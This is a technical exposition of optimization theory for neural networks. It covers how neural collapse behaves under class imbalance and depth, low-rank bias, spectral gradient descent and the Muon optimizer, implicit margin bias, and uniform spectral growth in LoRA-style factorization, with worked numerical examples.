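With two classes, Hadamard initialization also leaves only one mode, so equalization only matters when there are more classes. The proof covers class counts of 4, 8, 16 and so on, and it assumes balanced classes, balanced layers and modes that all start positive. For other numbers of classes, neural collapse is still the best solution to the margin problem, but the proof that gradient flow reaches it does not apply.

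### Imbalanced classes

If some classes have more examples than others, the singular values of the centred label matrix are no longer equal. With two classes of 100 examples each and two of 10, the singular values are 10 for the mode separating the two large classes, about 7.4 for the one separating large from small, and about 3.2 for the one separating the two small classes. When the weights are near zero, the flow under cross-entropy depends on this matrix just as it does under squared loss, so from a small initialization the two large classes separate from each other first.

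In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with these class sizes, using cross-entropy and the Adam optimizer. The network separated the large classes from each other by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. Giving examples from small classes more weight in the loss produced balanced progress by step 70.

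Their theory covers the two-layer features model with squared loss and vanishingly small initialization. Without reweighting, the last mode takes 3.2 times as long to appear as the first. Class weights proportional to one over the square root of class size reduce this ratio to about 1.13, and keep it below 1.42 for any degree of imbalance. The final logits are the same with and without reweighting, so it only helps runs that stop early.

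For the end of training, *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) studies cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the logit matrix becomes proportional to the centred label matrix, so its singular values approach the ratio 10 : 7.4 : 3.2 rather than equality. All training examples still have the same margins. The singular values differ only because the columns of large classes occur more often.

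The classifier weights do lose their symmetry. If the layers are balanced, the singular values of W are proportional to the square roots of the singular values of the logits. In the example above, the weight vectors of the two large classes are then about 117° apart and those of the two small classes about 85° apart, compared with 109.5° when all classes are the same size.

Equal margins on the training data don't guarantee equal accuracy on new data. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) analyses one-layer classifiers on Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples. Training them with cross-entropy leads to the maximum-margin classifier, which can be very inaccurate on small classes because noise from the large classes' examples dominates the small classes' weight vectors.

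The result in *Imbalance Trouble* describes the best solutions as the penalty vanishes. It does not show that unpenalized gradient flow reaches the same geometry. The proof for Hadamard initialization requires balanced classes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also leave open how imbalance affects the speed of convergence.

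## Cross-entropy with more layers equalizes only some modes

With two layers and a Hadamard start, cross-entropy brings all the singular values of the logit matrix to equality. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* extends that model by putting L weight matrices, instead of one, on top of the freely trained features. The logit matrix is then a product of L + 1 factors, and L = 1 is the two-layer case. Hadamard initialization still keeps the singular vectors fixed. If the layers are balanced, the modes obey

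daᵢ/dt = aᵢ^(2L/(L+1)) bᵢ/D,

where aᵢ, bᵢ and D mean the same as before, up to the units of time. The exponent comes from the product of layers, just as under squared loss. Dividing by aᵢ gives a relative growth rate of

aᵢ^p bᵢ/D, with p = (L − 1)/(L + 1).

The power p is 0 for L = 1, 1/3 for L = 2 and 1/2 for L = 3, and it approaches 1 as L grows. The factor bᵢ/D still tends to be smaller for large modes, which equalized them with two layers. The new factor aᵢ^p is larger for large modes, so it counteracts this effect.

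### Gaps widen early

While the logits are near zero, all classes are equally likely and bᵢ/D is close to 1 for every mode. For L > 1, aᵢ^(−p) then falls at the same constant rate in every mode, so the difference in aᵢ^(−p) between any two modes stays the same. For example, if L = 2 and two modes start at 0.002 and 0.001, their values of a^(−1/3) start at 7.94 and 10. When the larger mode reaches 0.1, the smaller one is at about 0.013, and their ratio has grown from 2 to 7.5.

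The paper calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect. Because cross-entropy sets no finite targets, an early lead can become permanent.

### When equality is stable

Let μ be the average of the K − 1 modes, and write each mode as μ(1 + εᵢ) with small εᵢ. To first order, a mode slightly above the average has a bᵢ that is lower by the fraction μεᵢ and a factor aᵢ^p that is higher by the fraction pεᵢ. Its lead therefore shrinks only if

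μ > (L − 1)/(L + 1).

The same calculation gives dεᵢ/dμ = (p/μ − 1)εᵢ, so εᵢ is proportional to μ^p e^(−μ). If training starts at μ = 0.001, small relative differences grow about 5-fold for L = 2 and 14-fold for L = 3 before they begin to shrink.

The threshold is always below 1, but the margins there are Kμ, so a network can give the correct class a very high probability by the time it reaches the threshold. With 16 classes and L = 3, the margins are 8 and that probability is 99.5%.

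### Half the modes fall behind

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* works out an example in which the modes alternate between two values, γ, δ, γ, …, δ, γ. The flow preserves this pattern. The classes form K/2 pairs, and the γ modes separate the two classes within each pair, while the δ modes do not. The margin within a pair is Kγ, and every other margin is K(γ + δ)/2. This gives

b = 2e^(−Kγ) + (K − 2)e^(−K(γ+δ)/2) for the γ modes,

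b = Ke^(−K(γ+δ)/2) for the δ modes.

When γ is larger than δ, the loss favours the δ modes, but never by more than a factor of K/(K − 2). The γ modes have an advantage of (γ/δ)^p from their size. The ratio γ/δ must therefore grow once

γ/δ > (K/(K − 2))^((L+1)/(L−1)).

From then on the condition holds, and the ratio goes to infinity. For four classes, the threshold is 8 with L = 2 and 4 with L = 3. For 16 classes, it is only 1.49 with L = 2 and 1.31 with L = 3. With L = 1 the exponent is infinite, so no lead is large enough.

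Below the threshold, the result depends on the size of the initialization. The table shows two runs with four classes and L = 2, both with an initial ratio of 2.

| γ modes | δ mode, start at 0.02 and 0.01 | Ratio | δ mode, start at 0.002 and 0.001 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.041 | 3.1 | 0.016 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.053 | 19 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.21 | 38 |
| no limit | no limit | 1 | about 3.1 | infinite |

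The smaller start gives the gap more time to widen, and the ratio passes 8 while the logits are still small. The weak mode then never grows beyond about 3.1, because δ^(−1/3) falls at most twice as fast as γ^(−1/3) and so is still positive when γ^(−1/3) reaches zero.

In the second run, the KL divergence from equality goes to infinity, whereas with two layers it can only fall. The paper shows the start of such a run for 16 classes and L = 2, with γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1.

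The δ modes need not be exactly equal for this to happen. If they are small enough, they keep shrinking relative to the γ modes. The γ modes approach one another if their own average exceeds (L − 1)/(L + 1). The normalized logit matrix then ends with K/2 equal singular values and the rest zero.

The surviving modes must together separate every pair of classes. Each Hadamard mode splits the classes into two halves, so K classes need at least log₂K modes. With four classes, one strong mode alone would leave two pairs of classes, with identical logits within each pair. The errors within those pairs eventually make at least one weak mode grow, however small it is at the start.

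### Why a few modes can be enough

The two-layer margin problem, which minimizes the sum of squared weights while keeping every margin at least 1, carries over to deeper models. For a given logit matrix with singular values σᵢ, the smallest possible sum is

(L + 1) Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/(L+1)).

With more factors, the exponent approaches zero and the sum comes closer to counting the nonzero singular values. The table gives the cost, divided by L + 1, of three solutions for ten classes with one example per class. Neural collapse needs nine singular values of 1. The second solution groups the classes into five pairs and needs five singular values of 2. The two class vectors in each pair point in opposite directions, and different pairs are perpendicular. The third solution spaces the class vectors evenly around a circle and needs two singular values of about 26.

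| L | Neural collapse | Opposite pairs | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| infinite | 9 | 5 | 2 |

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves that neural collapse is not a global minimum for L = 2 with six or more classes, or for L ≥ 3 with four or more. It is still a local minimum, so training can still end there.

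Low-rank solutions need less weight norm to produce logits of a given size, because multiplying their factors shrinks the product less. If each factor has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal nonzero singular values, each of those values is 1/√r, and the product of L + 1 factors has norm r^(−L/2). For L = 3, five modes give logits about 2.4 times as large as nine modes do. Neural collapse has wider angles between classes, but a low-rank solution can still have larger margins because its logits are larger.

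Gradient flow doesn't always find the solution that minimizes the quantity in the table. For four classes and L = 2, that quantity is 3 for neural collapse and 3.17 for opposite pairs. The second run above ends at opposite pairs because it starts from a small initialization.

### Softmax codes

The circle is an example of a softmax code. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) introduced softmax codes for networks with many more classes than feature dimensions, such as language models, where every vocabulary item is a class. Neural collapse requires at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so these networks must arrange their class vectors differently.

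A softmax code is an arrangement of K points on a sphere, one per class, that makes the smallest distance from any point to the convex hull of the others as large as possible. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains those other points. With enough dimensions, the softmax code is the arrangement seen in neural collapse, and in two dimensions it is a regular polygon. For ten classes, each corner of the polygon is 0.19 from the hull of the others, compared with 1.11 under neural collapse. Jiang and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 classes with ten feature dimensions, and its class weights approached a softmax code when they multiplied the logits by a large factor before the softmax.

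Something similar happens in a deep linear model, even when its width is not limited. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves that the regular polygon becomes the best solution as L goes to infinity, among positive semidefinite logit matrices with class vectors of equal length and no variation within classes. A rank-one logit matrix cannot classify more than two classes correctly, because its columns are all multiples of one vector, and the largest logit in each column must therefore be in the position of that vector's largest or smallest entry.

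The evidence for finite L is experimental. With L = 10, every run that converged to rank two had evenly spaced class vectors. With L = 4, networks that converged to rank r had almost the same normalized margins as two-layer networks with r hidden units. These runs used a small weight penalty for the first 200,000 of 300,000 epochs, so they don't completely isolate the effect of depth.

### Effective rank in experiments

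The experiments measure effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares. Chou and colleagues used a ratio instead, but both measures give r for r equal singular values. With 16 classes and a Hadamard start, the average effective rank fell from 15 at L = 1 to about 4 for large L, and the minimum is log₂16 = 4. Hadamard initialization rules out the polygon here because it keeps the singular vectors fixed. For L = 3, larger starting values led to a higher effective rank, as expected if the gaps had less time to widen.

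Two networks with ten classes, L = 3 and width 100 were trained from random starts. One reached an effective rank of 8.9, close to neural collapse, and the other reached 4.3.

The same trend appeared in ResNet-20 image classifiers (a standard convolutional design) trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without any weight penalty. The networks had one to eight extra ReLU layers at the end. With one extra layer, the effective rank was about 9, as neural collapse predicts for ten classes. It fell with more extra layers, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With three extra layers, widening them from 50 to 200 units generally raised the rank.

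### Weight decay and the persistence of neural collapse

Low-rank alternatives were first found in models with weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, studied squared loss with ReLU layers on top of free features. They proved that deep neural collapse, in which several successive layers have the collapsed geometry, does not minimize the loss plus the penalty for L = 3 with at least ten classes, or for L ≥ 4 with at least six. For ten classes, their alternative assigns one class to each of the ten lines that connect five points. The intermediate matrices then need rank 5 instead of 10, and the last ReLU raises the rank to 10 so that the outputs can fit the labels.

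Gradient descent found such solutions too. In ten runs with L = 4 and ten classes, the intermediate ranks were between 5 and 8. In full image networks with strong weight decay, the ranks were 5 to 7 on MNIST and 8 to 9 on CIFAR-10. Examples of the same class still shared one feature vector, so only the arrangement of the classes changed.

Súkeník and colleagues attributed this to the weight-decay penalty, which in a deep linear model has the same formula as the objective in the margin problem above. Later results without weight decay show that depth alone is enough to cause it.

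This makes it harder to explain why neural collapse is so common in practice. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) looked for an explanation in the loss surface of deep linear models trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. When weight decay is small, the loss has no direction of downward curvature at some collapsed solutions, so gradient descent can get stuck there. Many different weights also produce the same logits, and in wide networks this family of weights is larger for neural collapse than for lower-rank solutions. As the width grows, the number of free dimensions for neural collapse approaches (K − 1)/r times the number for a solution of rank r, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes and rank five, this factor is 1.8.

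Training need not reach a larger family more often, and Garrod and Keating present the argument as a heuristic. Their experiments fit the argument, since neural collapse was unlikely in narrow networks and became more likely as the width increased. Weaker penalties also tended to make it more likely. Some runs ended with some of the classes in a smaller version of neural collapse and the rest in opposite pairs.

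*The Implicit Bias of Depth* adds an explanation by proving that in very wide networks with small random weights, the modes start growing almost equally at any depth, as they do with two layers. Equality is unstable at this stage, so small gaps widen, but μ may pass (L − 1)/(L + 1) before they become large. After that, gradient flow shrinks the gaps. For L = 3, the formula for εᵢ implies that a 1% difference at μ = 0.001 would grow to only about 14% before shrinking.

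Architecture may also matter. Most of the networks in the original experiments on neural collapse had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The VGG networks, which lack them and are closest to the deep linear model, showed the weakest collapse.

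## Spectral gradient descent grows every mode at the same speed

Under gradient flow, the speed of a mode depends on the size of its gradient component and, with more than one layer, on the mode's own strength. Spectral gradient descent removes both influences from the update of each weight matrix. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and let G = UΣVᵀ be its singular value decomposition, restricted to the nonzero singular values. The step is

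W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

Spectral gradient descent keeps the singular vectors of the gradient and sets each nonzero singular value to one. If the running example uses a single matrix, the first gradient has singular values 3.99 and 0.99. Gradient descent moves the strong mode about four times as far as the weak one, while spectral gradient descent moves both by η.

### Steepest descent in the spectral norm

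The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures the length of a step. A small step −Q changes the loss by about −⟨G, Q⟩, where ⟨G, Q⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If gᵢ are the singular values of G, then

⟨G, Q⟩ = Σᵢ gᵢ uᵢᵀQvᵢ.

The spectral norm of Q is its largest singular value. If this norm is at most 1, Q cannot lengthen any vector, so each uᵢᵀQvᵢ is at most 1. The sum ΣgᵢuᵢᵀQvᵢ is then at most Σgᵢ, the nuclear norm of the gradient, and Q = UVᵀ reaches this bound. Limiting the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) instead gives Q = G/‖G‖_F, the direction of ordinary gradient descent.

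In the running example, the spectral step initially lowers the loss at a rate of 3.99 + 0.99 = 4.98, compared with 4.11 for the normalized gradient. But the spectral step has a Frobenius norm of √2, so its rate per unit of Frobenius norm is only 3.52. Each step lowers the loss fastest per unit of its own norm, so the choice of norm needs a separate justification.

Su (2025), in *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization*, looks for a justification for spectral gradient descent in the curvature of the loss. The model adds to the linear term −⟨G, Q⟩ a penalty that depends only on how much the step changes the layer's outputs, averaged over random input directions. If the penalty grows with the square of the change, the best step is proportional to the gradient. If it grows faster, the best step still has the gradient's singular vectors, and its singular values keep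 their order, but their ratios are closer to 1. Making them all equal is optimal only in the limit where the penalty switches abruptly from small to large. In measurements on GPT-2, an early language model, the penalty for larger changes typically grew like a power of about 2.2. Su's model therefore supports making the singular values more equal, but not necessarily completely equal.

### Muon and the Newton–Schulz iteration

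Computing a singular value decomposition for every weight matrix at every step would be too slow for a large network. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in December 2024, approximates UVᵀ using only matrix multiplications. It first forms a running average of the gradients,

Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₜ,

usually with β = 0.95. It then divides the average, or a mixture of the average and the latest gradient, by its Frobenius norm plus a tiny constant ε. The singular values of the resulting matrix X lie between 0 and 1. Finally, Muon applies the Newton–Schulz step

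X → aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X

several times, usually five. The product XXᵀX has the singular vectors of X and the cubes of its singular values. Each step therefore changes a singular value x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵ without turning the singular vectors.

The deep-learning library PyTorch uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315 by default. With these coefficients, the gradient in the running example has singular values 0.97 and 0.24 after normalization, and 0.74 and 0.75 after five steps. According to a comment in the original Muon code, reproduced in the materials-modelling package NequIP, the coefficients maximize the slope at zero. Five steps multiply a very small singular value by about 3.4445⁵ ≈ 485, so a value of 0.001 rises to 0.47. However, the values never settle at 1 and keep moving between roughly 0.7 and 1.15. The cubic step x → 1.5x − 0.5x³ converges to 1, but five steps multiply a very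 small value by only 7.6.

Muon therefore grows modes at only approximately the same speed, and modes whose gradient components are below about a thousandth of the total grow more slowly. PyTorch's version also applies only to the weight matrices of hidden layers, and a standard optimizer such as AdamW updates the other parameters.

Muon spread quickly. Su recounts that by February 2025 it had matched AdamW on a 16-billion-parameter language model using about 52% as much computation, and that by July a developer had used it to train a trillion-parameter model.

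### One layer

For a single matrix with whitened inputs and an aligned start, the gradient component of mode i is −(sᵢ − σᵢ). Flattening keeps only its sign. In the small-step limit, spectral gradient flow, each mode moves at speed 1 until it reaches its target and then stops:

σᵢ(t) = min(σᵢ(0) + t, sᵢ).

In the running example, the weak mode finishes at t = 0.99 and the strong one at t = 3.99.

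Vasudeva and colleagues derive this solution for a start at zero and jointly diagonalizable data, where mode i has input variance λᵢ, correlation cᵢ and target cᵢ/λᵢ. The two methods then give

gradient flow: σᵢ(t) = (cᵢ/λᵢ)(1 − e^(−λᵢt)),

spectral gradient flow: σᵢ(t) = min(t, cᵢ/λᵢ).

The correlation and the variance set a mode's speed under gradient flow, but under spectral gradient flow they affect only the value at which it stops growing. In the earlier example with classes that make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the data, the targets are 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62. At t = 0.615, all three modes have reached 0.615 under spectral flow, and the mode for the rarest class has reached its target. Under gradient flow, the modes are at 0.26, 0.16 and 0.11 at that time. Each method has its own learning rate, so the two time scales are not directly comparable, but the ratios between modes can be compared.

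With finite steps, a mode doesn't stop exactly at its target. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the target is 1, a mode at 0.96 jumps to 1.06, then back to 0.96, and keeps alternating. This happens because orthogonalization amplifies the small remaining error in the mode's direction to a full-size step. Gradient descent avoids this oscillation when its learning rate is small enough, because its steps shrink along with the error. The discrete-time formula of Vasudeva and colleagues omits the oscillation, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports it in simulations of two-layer networks, where adding momentum did not remove it.

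In simulations by Vasudeva and colleagues, Muon with β = 0.9 nevertheless stayed close to the spectral solution, both for exactly diagonalizable data and for 2,000 random samples with a random start.

### Why rescaling the whole gradient is not enough

Spectral gradient descent changes the length of the update as well as its direction. One might therefore suspect that the weak modes catch up simply because the steps stay large when the gradient is small. Normalized gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its Frobenius norm, separates the two effects. Its flow for a single matrix is

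dσᵢ/dt = rᵢ/R, with rᵢ = cᵢ − λᵢσᵢ and R = √(Σⱼ rⱼ²).

Normalization divides every mode's speed by the same R, so the ratios between the speeds are the same as under gradient flow. The matrix therefore follows the same path, but at a different speed. In the running example, the modes start at speeds 0.97 and 0.24. The matrix moves in a straight line towards M at speed 1, and both modes arrive at t = 4.11. Making the modes' speeds equal would require dividing each by its own |rᵢ|, which is what replacing the singular values with ones does.

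When Vasudeva and colleagues simulated the three-class example, normalized gradient descent converged much faster than gradient descent but followed the same trajectory.

### Several aligned layers

Now take L aligned layers that all have strength a in a given mode, so that σ = a^L. The gradient component for each layer is −a^(L−1)(s − a^L). The factor a^(L−1) caused the long waits under gradient flow. Flattening removes it together with the error, and leaves da/dt = 1 until the mode reaches its target. Each layer's strength is then a₀ + t, and

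σ(t) = min((σ₀^(1/L) + t)^L, s).

A mode finishes at time s^(1/L) − σ₀^(1/L). With two layers, the running example gives the following values.

| Time | Strong mode | Weak mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 6.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 1.9 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The weak mode finishes first, at time 0.9, and the strong one finishes at 1.9, the reverse of the order under gradient flow. Also unlike gradient flow, a smaller start causes almost no delay. If both modes start at one millionth, they finish at 0.999 and 1.999. The flow does not slow down near saddle points, because a mode moves at the same speed however small its gradient is, unless the gradient is exactly zero.

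If all modes start equal, depth changes only the timing of spectral gradient descent. With any number of layers, both modes of the running example rise together to 1, and then the strong one continues alone to 4. A run that stops at a loss of 0.41 has singular values of 3.09 and 1.00 at every depth. Under gradient flow, by contrast, adding a second layer reduced the weak mode at this loss from 0.78 to 0.10.

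The gap between the finishing times narrows as layers are added.

| Layers | Weak mode finishes | Strong mode finishes | Ratio of the times | Ratio for a vanishing start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 3.99 | 4.03 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 2.11 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.37 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 1.15 |

The last column is 4^(1/L), which tends to 1 as the number of layers L grows. Vasudeva and colleagues give this formula for any two targets, with the ratio of the targets in place of 4. For the 50 and 20 percent classes, the common class finishes 30% later than the rare one with one layer, 14% later with two and 7% later with four. The formula is exact only in the limit where the starting value goes to zero. If the end-to-end starting value stays at 0.01 as L grows, as in the running example, the ratio of the times tends to ln(400)/ln(100)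 ≈ 1.30 instead.

Vasudeva and colleagues also conclude that depth speeds up the learning of every mode. From a start near zero, their formula implies this only for targets above 1. A mode with a target of 0.25 reaches it at t = 0.25 with one layer and at t = 0.5 with two.

An imbalance between the layers changes the path of the weak and strong modes under gradient flow, but not under spectral flow. Both factors of a two-layer mode, a and b, grow at speed 1 under spectral flow, so it conserves a − b, whereas gradient flow conserves a² − b². With the unbalanced start from earlier, 3.16 in one layer and 0.003 in the other, the weak mode finishes at 0.29 and the strong one at 0.97.

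### Which mode finishes first

The weak mode finishes first in these examples because it has the smaller target. A different model shows that a small target and a weak learning signal need not go together. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses linear attention, a version of the transformer's attention mechanism without the softmax. The model learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Each attention head learns one principal direction of the data through a product of three factors, so an aligned start near zero gives

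σⱼ(t) = min(t³, τⱼ),

where the target τⱼ approaches 1/λⱼ for long inputs and λⱼ is the variance in that direction.

Directions with larger variance have smaller targets here, so they finish first under both methods. If one direction has four times the variance of another and both start equal, the lower-variance direction is learned about 16 times as late as the other under gradient flow, but only 1.59 times as late under spectral flow. The solution assumes alignment, but flattened updates do not produce it the way gradient flow does from a small initialization.

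### Without finite targets, the modes become equal

In the deep classifiers with cross-entropy loss and a Hadamard start, the gradient always favours growth in every mode that separates classes. Spectral flow therefore increases every factor's strength in these modes at speed 1 forever. If two modes start at 0.03 and 0.01 in each of three factors, the ratio of their end-to-end strengths is 27 at the start but

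((0.03 + t)/(0.01 + t))³

later, which is 1.06 at t = 1. The ratio tends to one for any number of factors. Gradient flow on the same model could leave half of the modes behind when it had three or more factors. Spectral flow also replaces the logarithmic growth of the logits by growth like a power of time, since its steps don't shrink as the loss falls.

### The margin that spectral descent maximizes

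Under whitened squared loss, gradient flow and spectral flow take different paths to the same matrix. On separable classification data, where infinitely many directions bring the loss to zero, they can also end up with different classifiers. In *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) study a one-layer classifier trained with cross-entropy. The maximum spectral-norm margin, γ, is the largest minimum margin on the training data that a weight matrix with spectral norm at most 1 can achieve. They prove that the normalized margin of spectral descent approaches γ. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the gap after t steps is at most of order (ln t + n)/√t for n training examples.

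The proof compares the growth of the weights with the growth of the margin. Each step has a spectral norm equal to the learning rate, so the norm of W grows by at most that amount. To first order, the step lowers the loss by the learning rate times the nuclear norm of the gradient, which is at least γ times the average probability the model gives to wrong classes. Late in training, that average almost equals the loss, so each step lowers the logarithm of the loss by at least about γ times the learning rate. The smallest margin therefore grows at least γ times as fast as the norm, apart from errors that become negligible. By definition, γ is the largest possible ratio of margin to norm.

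A two-class example shows how this preference differs from that of gradient descent. Suppose a single training example has margin 2w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the diagonal entries of the weight matrix. Gradient descent maximizes the margin for a given Frobenius norm and ends with w₁ twice as large as w₂. The spectral norm depends only on the larger entry, so raising the smaller one to match it increases the margin without increasing the norm. The solution with the largest margin for a given spectral norm therefore has w₁ = w₂.

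The theorem concerns the margin and does not always determine the matrix. If the margin were just w₁, any w₂ between −w₁ and w₁ would give the same spectral norm.

### When Muon loses the spectral margin

The spectral-margin result also holds for Muon with exact orthogonalization, but practical Muon uses a fixed number of Newton–Schulz steps and a positive ε. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that in two-class linear problems, these two choices together lead Muon to the solution with the largest margin in Frobenius norm, which gradient descent also reaches.

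The cause is the division by ‖G‖ + ε. As the loss goes to zero, so does the gradient, and eventually it is much smaller than ε. The normalized matrix is then approximately G/ε, and all its singular values are tiny. Near zero, the Newton–Schulz polynomial is almost a straight line, so it multiplies all of them by the same factor, 485 for the standard five steps. The update becomes

W ← W − (485η/ε)G,

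plus an error of order ‖G‖². This is ordinary gradient descent with a large learning rate. Wu and colleagues show that the errors have a finite sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path. Because the weights on that path grow without limit, both have the same final direction.

With the default ε of 10⁻⁷, this change comes extremely late. The factor of 485 has to act on values well below 1/485, so the gradient norm must fall below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For examples of ordinary size, the loss must be about that small too. The theorem also limits the learning rate. For logistic loss and examples of length 1, the limit is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the default settings. For exponential loss, the limit is far less strict and does not depend on ε.

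These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Wu and colleagues trained on the example with margin 2w₁ + w₂ for 500,000 steps, using exponential loss. Their learning rate was 0.05, about a hundred times the theorem's limit for the standard polynomial. With five Newton–Schulz steps and a positive ε, the ratio w₁/w₂ still moved towards 2, and did so earlier when ε was larger.

Setting ε to zero does not by itself restore the spectral margin. In this example, the gradient's direction never changes, so every update has the same ratio between its two modes, and a run that starts from zero keeps that ratio. The table compares the final ratios.

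| Update | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 |
| Exact spectral descent | 1 |
| One cubic step, ε = 0 | 1.57 |
| Five cubic steps, ε = 0 | 1.00002 |
| Five standard steps, ε = 0 | 0.62 |
| Five steps of either kind, ε > 0 | 2 in the long run |

With the standard polynomial, the mode with the smaller gradient component ends up larger, so the solution maximizes neither margin. More Newton–Schulz steps don't reliably help, because the polynomial's values never settle. For the cubic polynomial, Wu and colleagues prove that the solution again maximizes the spectral margin, even with a fixed positive ε, if the number of Newton–Schulz steps grows like the logarithm of training time. Their schedule uses 35 Newton–Schulz steps at training step 1,000 and 69 at step one million. Their proof for the standard polynomial needs a randomized ε that changes with the size of the gradient, and it is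 still unknown whether any schedule works for that polynomial with a fixed positive ε.

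## Two factors updated separately by Muon from a random start

The equal-speed solution for several layers assumed an aligned start. Now consider two factors A and B that start out of line with each other and with the target M. Spectral gradient flow flattens their gradients separately:

dA/dt = orth((M − AB)Bᵀ), dB/dt = orth(Aᵀ(M − AB)),

where orth replaces every nonzero singular value by one. The product AB then moves at (dA/dt)B + A(dB/dt). Both updates are flat, but the factors that multiply them are not. Suppose A is zero and B is aligned with the target and has singular values 0.02 and 0.01. The two modes of AB then start at speeds 0.02 and 0.01, not at equal speeds. If B is random, its singular vectors don't match the target's either, so there is no obvious reason for the modes of AB to grow together.

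Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* that the singular values of a product AB grow equally when Muon updates A and B separately. They first noticed this while fine-tuning language models with LoRA, which freezes a trained weight matrix and learns only a low-rank correction AB. They then studied the loss ½‖AB − M‖² with LoRA's usual start, in which A is zero and B has small Gaussian entries.

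### Why the product grows evenly

A short calculation for the early phase shows what happens. Let M = USVᵀ have rank r, and let the hidden layer have r units. The first flattened update of A has the form UO, where O is an r × r orthogonal matrix that depends on the random start. As long as AB is small compared with M, the flow has the solution

A = tUO, B = B(0) + tOᵀVᵀ.

To check the equation for A, write SVᵀB(0)ᵀ = HO with H symmetric and positive. Then MBᵀ = U(H + tS)O, and flattening removes the symmetric positive part in the middle, which leaves UO at all times. The product is

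AB = t²UVᵀ + tUOB(0).

The first term has the target's singular vectors and r singular values equal to t². The second term's singular values are at most t times the largest singular value of B(0), so the first term dominates once t is well above B(0)'s largest singular value. Each factor contains the arbitrary matrix O, but O cancels in the product.

### The theorem on equal speed

Kang and colleagues study the whole run, including the approach to the targets. Exact flattening sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to one, so it is discontinuous where a singular value reaches zero. To avoid this, they replace each singular value g with g/√(g² + β). With β = 10⁻⁸, a singular value of 0.001 becomes 0.995, and one of 0.00001 becomes 0.1.

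In the target's coordinates, the factors are X = UᵀA and Z = BV. Each diagonal entry dᵢ of XZ measures how strongly AB represents the target's i-th mode. The off-diagonal entries mix modes, and a further part of AB acts on input directions that the target ignores. If both of these are at most δ in size, the singular values of AB differ from the dᵢ by order δ.

The theorem assumes that the target's nonzero singular values are distinct and that a mode counts as active while it is more than ε below its target. The entries of B start at a scale γ of order √ε, and β is of order ε³. After a short initial period, every active mode obeys

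d√dᵢ/dt = 1 + O(ε^(1/4)),

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−cr) for some constant c. Up to the error term, this is the two-layer solution for an aligned start, so modes that start near zero again rise together and the one with the smallest target finishes first. The guarantee is loose, since even ε = 0.0001 gives ε^(1/4) = 0.1, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

The proof also has a gap. Kang and colleagues compare the run with one that starts from only the diagonal parts of X and Z, and bound the distance between the two by γe^(LT), where T is the length of the run and L measures how sharply the velocity changes with the weights. But L is at least of order 1/√β, so when β shrinks like ε³, the exponential grows far faster than γ falls. The proof also assumes that X and Z are each nearly diagonal, which can't hold for most random starts, because rotating the hidden units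 changes X and Z but neither AB nor the distribution of the starting weights. The early solution above suggests that the conclusion is still right, since only the product needs to be nearly diagonal.

For a rank-one target and a single hidden unit, a direct proof avoids this problem. If both factors start with length γ, their strengths in the target's mode never differ by more than about 1.4γ under exact flattening.

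The simulation used a 60 × 70 target of rank five with singular values 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7. The entries of B started at a scale of 0.001, and the learning rate was 0.01. The largest singular value of such a B is about 0.011, so at t = 0.5, or step 50, the even term in the early solution is 0.25 and the uneven one is at most 0.006. The singular values of AB grew together and levelled off in order from smallest to largest. Under the aligned formula min(t², s), they would level off at about steps 84, 122, 173, 224 and 283. Plain gradient descent learned the modes one at a time, starting with the largest, and its loss fell much more slowly. The dᵢ stayed close to the singular values throughout the spectral run, and the curves of √dᵢ had nearly identical slopes.

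### Does the flow always reach the target?

Kang and colleagues prove that from almost every start, either the smoothed flow converges to a global minimum or the factors grow without limit. Apart from global minima, every point where the gradient is zero is a saddle with a direction of downward curvature, and almost all runs avoid these saddles.

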